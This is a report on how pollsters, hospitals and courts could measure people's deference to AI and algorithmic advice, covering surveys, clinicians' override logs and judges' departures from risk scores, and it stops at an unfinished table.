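Pollsters could use trust in AI as a stand-in for deference to it if people who express more trust also defer more. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) looked for this link in answers from 610 people. They define "algority" as the tendency to treat algorithms as authorities on what is true, as people might otherwise treat human experts.

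Their questionnaire combined standard items on trust in automation, such as whether automated systems generally work well, with hypothetical situations. In one, the respondent is falsely accused of a crime and chooses between a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and several combinations of these. In another, the respondent is driving to a friend's house when the friend's directions and the navigation system disagree. In a third, an AI is consistently more accurate than the average expert at a high-risk task, and the respondent says who should have the last word.

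People with more trust in automation tended to give more deferential answers, but only slightly. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.15, for believing a dating app's prediction, to 0.26, for replacing experts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so trust accounted for about 2% to 7% of the differences in those answers. Milella and Cabitza judge the differences too small to matter much in practice. Single questions are noisy, which lowers correlations, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. But both measures come from the same questionnaire, and nobody observed what respondents would do in a car or a courtroom.

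High algority is not necessarily a fault. One answer option for the high-risk question is that humans should keep the last word but may disagree with the AI only if they have solid evidence that it is wrong. For a system with a proven advantage, that is close to the policy Lange defends. The sample is also weak evidence about society, because Milella and Cabitza started with computer science students in Milan and had participants recruit others, and more than 60% of the sample was under 26. They pooled answers collected between November 2022 and January 2024. Still, the questions are directly about deference, and a pollster could put them to a representative sample each year.

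In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) compared stated trust with behavior among 59 nurses and 9 physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. On a single screen, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated it on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the AI had been right.

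Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the right ones. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones. Participants rated it about 3.5 on average, and 28 of the 68 accepted it.

Before seeing any case, participants also answered poll-style questions about their general trust in AI. Their answers did not clearly predict the ratings they later gave. Each extra point of general trust was associated with 0.07 points more trust in each recommendation (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.26). Wanting to use AI in their own practice was a better predictor. Because the two attitudes overlap and the analysis adjusted for both, general trust might have predicted the ratings better on its own. The sample of 68 was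 also too small to rule out a modest effect.

Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants' ratings of a recommendation predicted whether they accepted it, and such a test would be partly circular because one of the three ratings was likelihood of acting. They also did not record participants' answers before showing them the AI's recommendation, so the 50% acceptance rate for wrong recommendations may overstate how often the AI misled people. That rate counts 50 missing responses as rejections; excluding them raises it to 52%. Most participants were nurses, who do not ordinarily make these diagnoses themselves. The study found that people often accept advice they rate as less trustworthy, so pollsters could not conclude from falling trust that people had stopped following AI advice.

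### Questions about acting on advice and checking it

Some of the most direct survey questions about deference come from companies seeking press coverage. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a poll for Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, in which 18% of UK adults and 40% of Generation Z said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Since 43% of adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, about four in ten of those who asked had acted on it without a second opinion at least once.

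The poll is weaker evidence than the others because Advanced Television gives no sample size, interview dates or question wording, so nobody can work out its margin of error or repeat it. Its denominators are also unclear. The headline figure is more than 5 million people harmed by chatbot advice, which the text gives as 23% of "AI users". That implies about 22 million users, some 40% of UK adults, so "AI users" may mean only those who had asked for personal advice. Respondents judged for themselves whether wrong advice had caused a real problem, and the poll counted those answers as harm.

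Questions about what people have *ever* done would be misleading even in a careful poll. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice once in 2024 and regretted it would still answer yes in 2030, so the share answering yes can keep rising while people become more cautious. Asking about the past month would avoid this, and asking how many times people followed such advice in that month would be better still.

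There is less evidence on whether people check AI answers. According to GIJN, an organization for investigative journalists, the Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. People may open a source without comparing it with the answer, and they may report more checking than they do, which browsing records can test. ABC News reports that in a KFF survey, 56% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers. This figure measures confidence rather than checking, and confident people might check less.

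Journalists sometimes change the denominator of these figures. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% regularly click through, next to a figure of 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news. The 4% is probably the 42% of chatbot news users who do so, restated as a share of the whole population, since those users make up 10% of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of all US adults search for information with chatbots, but ABC News made the opposite change and reported this as 42% of chatbot users. The true share of users is about 86%. Anyone who compared one year's figure from a newspaper with the next year's from the pollster could mistake a change of denominator for a large trend.

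### How large a change must be to exceed chance

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people one year and a different 1,000 the next, and about half say they have acted on AI advice without checking it. Even if nothing has changed, the two percentages will differ a little because they come from different people. At the usual 5% significance level, a change between two waves has to exceed

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)**

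where *p* is the share who say yes and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two sample sizes. With *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 people in each wave, this is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 0.044. A rise from 50% to 54% could therefore be chance, but a rise to 55% would pass the test. The threshold is larger than the familiar margin of about three points for a single poll of 1,000, because both waves contain error.

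In practice the threshold is higher still, because pollsters weight answers to match the population, which usually makes the results less precise. For the survey of 5,119 people by Gottfried and colleagues, the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, but ABC News reports 1.6. The same proportional increase would raise the threshold for two waves of 1,000 to about five points.

If the true change is exactly this minimum of 4.4 points, two simple random samples of 1,000 people will miss it about half the time. The true change must be about 6.3 points for the samples to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For an observed change of two points to pass the test, each wave would need about 4,800 people. The threshold is much higher in small subgroups. If a poll of 1,000 includes 150 people under 30, a share near 50% in that group must change by more than 11 points to pass.

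*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later. Between two waves of 3,488 people, the size of the 2026 one, a change must be at least 2.3 points to be distinguished from chance, so concern may not have risen at all in that year. The rise from 37% in 2021 is far too large to be chance. On the Collective Intelligence Project's question about whether AI could make better decisions than politicians, a change between any two rounds would have to exceed about four points, and the "slightly more" reported each time probably falls short. Several small rises in a row are stronger evidence than one, though, and with six rounds a year an analyst can test for a trend across all of them.

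Interviewing the same people twice would let a survey detect smaller changes, because much of the variation between individuals cancels out. It would also show who changed, even if the average stayed steady because some people deferred more and others less.

### Changes that sampling error does not cover

Between 2024 and 2026, Pew changed both the wording of its chatbot question and the group it asked, and a larger sample does not correct for this. In 2024, it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked everyone whether they use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and then stopped would be more likely to say yes to the old question, so the change probably did not create the rise from 33% to 49% and may have hidden part of it. The figures for ChatGPT alone are more comparable through 2025 because the wording stayed the same.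 They were 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025.

The meaning of a survey question can also change while its wording stays the same. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people for the first time which technology came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and others named image generators or search engines. ChatGPT had not been released in 2021, when the question about concern and excitement was first asked. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI also rose, from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Part of the rise in concern may therefore be due to people having different technologies in mind. Repeating the open question every year would help analysts estimate how much.

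Average trust among users can also change because the group of users changes. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots and 60% of these users trust the answers. Then another 16% of adults start using them, perhaps because their employers require it, and only 40% of these new users trust the answers. Trust among users falls to about 53% although no individual has changed their mind. Surveys that report trust only among users need to separate new users from existing ones.

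Another problem is that people who sign up for paid online studies are likely to be more at ease with AI than their neighbors. The Collective Intelligence Project's trust figures come from *Global Dialogues*, survey rounds that recruit paid participants through a company called Prolific for online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Prolific says it matched the sample of 1,000 to the world's regions by population, but where participants were hard to reach, it let people from any country in the region join on a first-come, first-served basis.

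The results differ enough from those of other surveys to make this possible bias a serious concern. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 67% of participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey of US adults, 10% had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Differences in country and question wording explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Such a bias matters a great deal for claims about what "the world" thinks, but less for trends if it stays constant, because it then affects every wave equally.

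People may also hide how much they rely on AI. Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026), which draws on the Collective Intelligence Project's data, reports that most people want to conceal the extent of their AI use from friends and family. If the embarrassment fades, more people will admit to following a chatbot's advice, even if the number who follow it hasn't changed. Reported reliance could likewise fall without any change in behavior if employers or teachers start to punish AI use. Some people also cannot report their reliance accurately because they don't notice it. In the February 2026 survey, 10% of adults were unsure whether they ever read AI search summaries.

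A list experiment is a survey method for asking embarrassing questions. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half gets the same four plus a fifth, such as "last month I followed an AI's advice on something important without checking it." No one reveals which statements apply to them, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share for whom the fifth is true. Repeating the experiment every year alongside the direct question would show whether people had become more willing to admit reliance. But with 1,000 people and typical variation in the counts, the margin of error on a single estimate is about 12 points, so a yearly series would need samples many times larger than those in most of the polls described here.

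## How often doctors and nurses override AI recommendations

Hospital software records what clinicians do with each recommendation, so override records don't depend on what people remember or admit in surveys. They also go back further than most data on AI, because hospitals had automatic drug warnings long before chatbots. But overrides can fall because an AI has improved or because clinicians defer to it more, and it is often unclear what counts as an override.

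### What the software records

Researchers usually count an override when a doctor goes ahead with an order despite a software warning. For example, when a doctor orders an antibiotic, the software checks the order against the patient's file and opens a warning box if it finds a listed allergy. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or keep it and pick a reason from a menu. The software stores the warning, the response, the reason and the final order.

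An override record may not show whether the doctor disagreed with the software. Suppose three doctors get the same warning that two drugs together may raise a patient's potassium. The first reads it, checks the latest blood test and decides that the risk is small. The second dismisses it unread, as he did the previous thirty. The third is answering a nurse's question and closes the warning without noticing what it was. Only the first doctor disagreed with the software, but if all three leave the menu of override reasons on its first entry, their records are identical.

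Logs can also record an override when a doctor has followed the warning's advice. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings. Among the most common reasons for overriding a warning about two interacting drugs were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended".

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that the clinic network Penda Health runs in Nairobi using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews the notes so far and returns a color. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a box the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. If the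 clinician then changes something, the model checks again.

Penda tracks the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose not to act. Penda's staff also found obstacles unrelated to anyone's opinion of the AI. The software was slow, so advice came late, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

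The override rate also depends on how partial compliance is counted. In a later trial of the same tool, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if partly following the advice counts as following it, and about 80% if it doesn't. The experts rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about following it to be unjustified, which suggests that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem in this setting than following bad advice.

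Override counts also miss cases where the AI flags no problem. In visits where AI Consult's last rating of the treatment was green, independent physicians still found a treatment error 33.6% of the time. A clinician who stops checking when the green mark appears may well be deferring to the AI, but an override count can't record this because there is no recommendation to override.

### Why doctors override most drug warnings

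The older warnings follow fixed rules, such as "these two drugs interact". Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these warnings in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers who checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the larger primary studies, covers 24,849 drug interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of them, even though the warnings had already been screened to reduce the number of unimportant ones. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Some of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, including dangerous falls in blood pressure.

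Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for inappropriate overrides. People who get many warnings, most of them pointless, stop paying attention to any of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function over three years. Those who got 20 or fewer warnings overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who got more than 20 overrode 90.5%, which fits this explanation. Another possible reason for the gap is that frequent prescribers had more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about. But fatigue probably played some part, because reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of these overrides appropriate.

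Overriding a warning is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* reports a review of 382 warnings, of which 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who judged each one correctly would have overridden about 93% of them. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so relevant warnings were probably more common among all warnings than in this sample.

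The old baseline override rate is a poor measure of distrust because it depends on how often the software interrupts for no good reason and how tired of it people are. If a hospital replaced its rule-based alerts with an AI that raised fewer and better warnings, overrides could fall from 90% to 30% in a month without anyone becoming more willing to defer.

### What recent figures for AI tools count

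*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the longest-running data on an AI tool in live care. The tool flags hospital inpatients at high risk of dying and prompts a conversation about what care they want. Hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, could mark whether they agreed with an alert. Between December 2020 and December 2024, they responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them.

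The denominator leaves out alerts that nobody answered, and doctors who think little of the system may be the least likely to respond. The doctors responded after seeing the alert, so the 15.7% is closer to an override rate than to a rate of disagreement between independent judgments. They disagreed more often about younger and less severely ill patients and about certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. Changes in the mix of patients alone could therefore have moved the rate over the four years, which began during the pandemic.

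When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to document a conversation about the patient's wishes, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. But their agreement only weakly predicted which patients would die within 30 days. Saleska and colleagues scored this at about 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raising the AI's risk threshold from 25% to 50% scored about the same. A hospitalist who deferred to the stricter threshold would therefore have lost little accuracy, though the doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who later died.

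*Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 65 specialists about an AI that recommends antibiotics for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). The specialists agreed with the AI in 87.8% of 90 evaluations, which used written cases based on real patients rather than live care. They saw the AI's recommendation alongside the laboratory results before reporting whether it matched their own judgment, so a doctor who had no firm view beforehand could adopt the recommendation and truthfully report a match. Some of the researchers work for Arkstone, which makes the tool.

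The most dramatic fall in overrides involves no clinicians at all. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a scoring framework cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. They used records of 6,689 heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital, dating from 2001 to 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, read the records and produced diagnoses, and a formula then decided whether each one counted as overridden:

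**score = (weight × AI's confidence) + (weight × similarity to the recorded diagnosis) + (weight × length score)**

The computer recorded an override if the score fell below a threshold. The score's weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of how clear its own explanation was. The override rate fell because the researchers adjusted these settings.

This formula can produce a low rate even when the diagnoses are wrong. For explanations the model rated as highly clear, the weights are 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis and 0.2 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis of suitable length with a confidence score of 0.9 and the minimum similarity of 0.1 gets 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68 and passes, although it barely resembles what the hospital recorded. The formula also needs the recorded diagnosis, which a doctor deciding about a new patient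 does not have. The printed results also contain errors, such as Yu and colleagues giving 390 of 2,298 as 1.7% instead of 17%. The fall in the rate is therefore not sound evidence about doctors' behavior.

### When clinicians resist wrong advice and when they follow it

Experiments can show how clinicians respond to advice known to be wrong, which override logs rarely show. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals each considered 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to tablets. Only some cases included an AI's recommendation. Many decisions were the same with or without it, and the clinicians were able to spot and ignore incorrect advice. Where the advice had a statistically detectable effect, it made them less likely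 to choose the switch to tablets. They opened the AI's explanations 9% of the times they could have.

CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary from the research group itself, presents this as a challenge to worries about over-reliance. The experiment is rather small to support that conclusion. With 42 participants in two groups, about 21 people saw a given case with the AI and 21 without. If half of one group chose to switch, the other group would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed fairly large effects on single cases. CAMO-Net also notes that the push toward not switching fits the cautious culture that participants described in interviews. Advice that matches an existing habit is easy to accept, so it is hard to tell whether participants were following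 the AI or the habit.

Studies of image reading give stronger evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without.

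| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong AI advice, because they compare it with right advice, which itself helps readers, instead of with no advice. The mammogram AI was also simulated. The brain-scan figures include an unaided baseline, but each percentage is based on just 30 readings, so the finding that very experienced readers were not affected at all is less certain than it looks.

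*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* recorded answers before and after the AI's feedback and found a much smaller loss of accuracy. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. People may be harder to mislead once they have committed to an answer.

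Even in radiology, some evidence shows doctors overriding AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children with osteogenesis imperfecta* tested an AI on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. The radiologists did not simply follow the AI, though this sample favors them because an AI that most experts contradict is probably wrong. Using the AI also raised agreement among the radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. That could be because they read the X-rays more accurately or because they all tended to copy the AI.

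Experience may explain part of the contrast with the antibiotic study, where 62% of the participants were consultants, the most senior grade of British hospital doctor. Radiologists' own reports of when they trust AI are less helpful. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, of whom 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them and 3.1% when it conflicted with their first impression. If clinicians acted on such answers, an AI would rarely change a diagnosis, but in the ear study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements.

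### Seeing the AI's answer before or after deciding

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that shows how much an override count depends on whether doctors see the AI's analysis before or after writing their own answers. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six difficult written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group gave each case to the AI first and wrote their answers with its analysis in front of them. The other group wrote their own answers first and pasted them in with the case. The AI then gave its analysis and compared it with theirs, and the doctors kept or revised their answers.

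Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did a statistically significant 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. A hospital that cares mainly about good answers therefore has no obvious reason to make doctors answer before seeing the AI's opinion.

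When measuring deference, it matters a great deal whether doctors answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. In the group that answered first, the researchers could see what the AI changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They couldn't make this comparison for the AI-first group, because those doctors gave no answers before seeing the AI's. If a hospital moved the AI's answer from the end of the process to the beginning, overrides would probably fall, because doctors would build their opinions around it. The hospital would also lose the doctors' initial answers, which it would need to tell why overrides fell.

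The same ambiguity appears in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in treatment decisions. It distinguishes "confirmation", in which the clinician already had a plan and the AI agreed, from "acceptance", in which the clinician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. The final order matches the AI's recommendation in both cases, but only acceptance, which was rarer, counts as deference.

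When doctors answer first, their answers can influence the AI's if it can read them. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis anyway. Agreement would then rise because the AI's answer had moved toward the doctor's. To avoid this, the software should generate and store the AI's answer before giving it the doctor's.

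### The same clinicians over several months

Few studies follow the same people for long enough to show a change in how often they override AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) asked eight readers at two British hospital groups to review chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. In each session, a reader saw 18 images with an AI's findings and accepted or rejected those findings. The AI software did not change during the study, which rules out one common cause of drift in agreement.

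At one site, agreement with the AI started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that site had only four readers. One agreed with the AI more over time, another agreed less, and no individual's change was large enough to rule out chance. Their workload could have produced the rise, since they were junior radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical and on-call duties, while the readers at the stable site were experienced radiographers with time set aside.

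Luis and colleagues say that the pattern suggests growing automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish it from well-founded trust, because nobody established which AI findings were correct. Agreement could also rise harmlessly. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* said that, with use, they learned where the AI tended to err, checked those findings more carefully and moved faster through the rest. If that happened in Luis and colleagues' study, agreement should have risen on the AI's right answers and fallen on its wrong ones. The study also used old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

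From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging its verdicts on visits without displaying them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red verdict. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

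That early similarity is a reason to interpret override rates cautiously. Clinicians in shadow mode never saw the alerts and so could not override them, yet their records looked almost the same as those of colleagues who had been getting the alerts.

The later fall had two parts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI initially rated any part of the record red dropped from 45% to 35%. Clinicians also corrected more of what it flagged. Assuming every visit that ended in red had also begun in red, they left the problem uncorrected in roughly 80% to 90% of flagged visits at the start and about 57% at the end. A count of overrides among flagged visits would miss the drop in initial red ratings, which came from clinicians learning to anticipate what the AI would flag.

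Management caused much of the change. Penda made the software faster, coached its staff, and sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates along with their ranking among colleagues. Clinicians who know their employer is watching this rate have a reason to clear alerts even if they disagree with them. Still, some of the compliance was probably warranted. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the tool did not significantly change how many patients had treatment failure within 14 days.

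The best available figures for nurses compare whole departments before and after they introduced an AI. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three American emergency departments that recommends an urgency level for each new patient, which nurses can override. Between the 180 days before the departments introduced the tool and the 180 days after, the share of patients whom nurses placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

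A shift that large suggests that the AI influenced many decisions, and a hospital can detect such a shift without logging overrides. But the departments also saw 9.6% more patients afterward, and the mix of patients may have changed. The figures don't show how often a nurse would have chosen differently without the AI, or whether the nurse or the AI would have been right. Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher.

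### What a hospital should log

An override rate becomes informative when a hospital can separate a change in its staff from a change in everything else. That requires several things that ordinary logs leave out:

- **The clinician's judgment before the advice.** Without it, nobody can calculate the retention rate.
- **The AI's own answer and its version.** This includes the instructions and alert thresholds, which Penda adjusted during the first weeks.
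- **What the clinician saw.** The log should show whether and when the advice appeared, and whether the clinician opened it.
- **The case mix.** Age, severity and diagnosis all affected how often the hospitalists disagreed.
- **The final order.** Reviewers need to be able to recognize partial compliance.
- **The outcome, or an independent expert's verdict.** The hospital needs this for a sample of agreements and of cases without alerts too, because errors that the AI and the clinician share never appear among the overrides.

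Clinicians could be asked for their own answer before seeing the AI's in a random sample of visits. Asking every time would take longer and change the behavior under study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often clinicians keep their first answer when the AI disagrees, a hospital needs about 390 disagreements in each period. If clinicians disagree with the AI in 26% of cases, that means about 1,500 first answers per period. A network like Penda, with more than 1,000 visits a day, could collect them in a month by asking in one visit out of twenty. It would need somewhat longer to allow for the similarity among each clinician's answers. The same sample would show whether unaided judgment was getting worse, as researchers have reported in colonoscopy.

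Some systems already record a clinician's first judgment without a separate prompt. AI Consult reviews what a clinician has just written, so Penda's software has the diagnosis from both before and after the advice. This works only as long as clinicians write their diagnosis before they look at the advice.

The hospital also has to keep the records. At one of the two sites that Luis and colleagues studied, the platform deleted the raw data on the X-rays and the AI's outputs after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A trend in deference could take years to appear, and a hospital that does not save this data from the start cannot reconstruct it later.

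## How often judges, police and caseworkers depart from risk scores

Courts, police forces and prisons have kept the long records that most hospitals lack. Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and prison staff in Catalonia have scored inmates since 2009. These systems produce a risk score, a number or a level such as "low" or "high" that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, harm someone or miss a court date. An official then decides what to do.

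### From a checklist to a decision

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how this worked when Kentucky judges set bail, the conditions for leaving jail before trial, between 2011 and 2013:

1. A court employee interviewed the arrested person and filled in a checklist of yes/no questions, mostly about criminal history.
2. The answers added up to between 0 and 24 points. Up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.
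3. Within 24 hours of the person's arrival in jail, the employee phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points.
4. From June 2011, state law required judges to consider the risk level. It also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money.
5. The judge decided within a few minutes. A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

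Kentucky's legislature decided what judges should do about the risk the checklist predicted. Another state could have used the same point system and recommended release only for the lowest scores. A Kentucky judge who followed the recommendation was therefore deferring to lawmakers as well as to a formula.

Many of these formulas are very simple. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the official audit of the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, explains a short scale that predicts violence inside prison. An inmate gets 3 points each for a history of violence, bad conduct in prison and drug or alcohol problems, gets 2 points for lack of money, and loses 3 for having been convicted rather than awaiting trial. A convicted inmate with a violent past and no money scores 2, which is rated "low" because the cut-off for high risk is 5.

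Dribia does not count this formula as AI. The records are still useful because the formulas often stay the same for years. The weights in that scale date from 2010, and Kentucky did not change its calculation between March 2011 and June 2013. If officials depart from the scores less often over such a period, an improved tool can't be the reason, though it could be for a hospital AI that gets regular updates. The findings may not carry over to chatbots, since a checklist gives a score without supporting arguments.

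### American judges went back to their old habits

Albright used the 2011 law to measure how a recommendation affects judges' decisions when they already have the score. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. In data on about 131,000 cases, the law increased release without money bail by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from judges who began using the risk levels only when the law required it. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

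Even so, the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Much of that rate follows from where the legislature set the cut-off for recommending release without money bail. Before the law, 90% of defendants had scores that would later earn that recommendation, but judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. At least 58 of every 90 decisions that the recommendation would later cover, or 64%, were therefore already inconsistent with it. Albright notes that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing level of leniency. With that cut-off, judges making the same decisions would probably have overridden far fewer recommendations.

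Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the law's effects faded as judges returned to their previous habits. The two-thirds figure is consistent with this finding because it is close to judges' starting rate of 64%, although the studies selected their cases differently.

Judges in Virginia also appeared to use risk scores less over time. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores did influence judges after the state introduced them for sentencing. People with higher scores got longer sentences, and people with lower scores got shorter ones. But the median judge gave an alternative to prison to only about 40% of the people for whom the tool recommended one. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia's judges, cites Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from release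 recommendations up to 66% of the time.

Virginia judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rates as more likely to reoffend. Some of their departures from its recommendations had little to do with doubts about the score. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as systematic and suggest that judges had aims that the tool was not designed to serve.

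Neither state's record shows officials deferring more over time, which is some evidence against assuming that people always defer more to a tool as they get used to it. But in both states judges were resisting recommendations to be lenient, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can face political backlash. Judges might have responded differently over time to a tool that recommended caution.

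### What judges decide when they cannot see the score

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without a risk tool, whereas the override rates from Kentucky and Virginia don't show what each judge would have decided without one. Imai and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. The judge received the scores and a recommendation only in randomly selected cases. In every case, the judge could release the person on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or demand cash bail.

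A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares the decisions in about 1,900 cases with the tool's recommendations, whether or not the judge saw them.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
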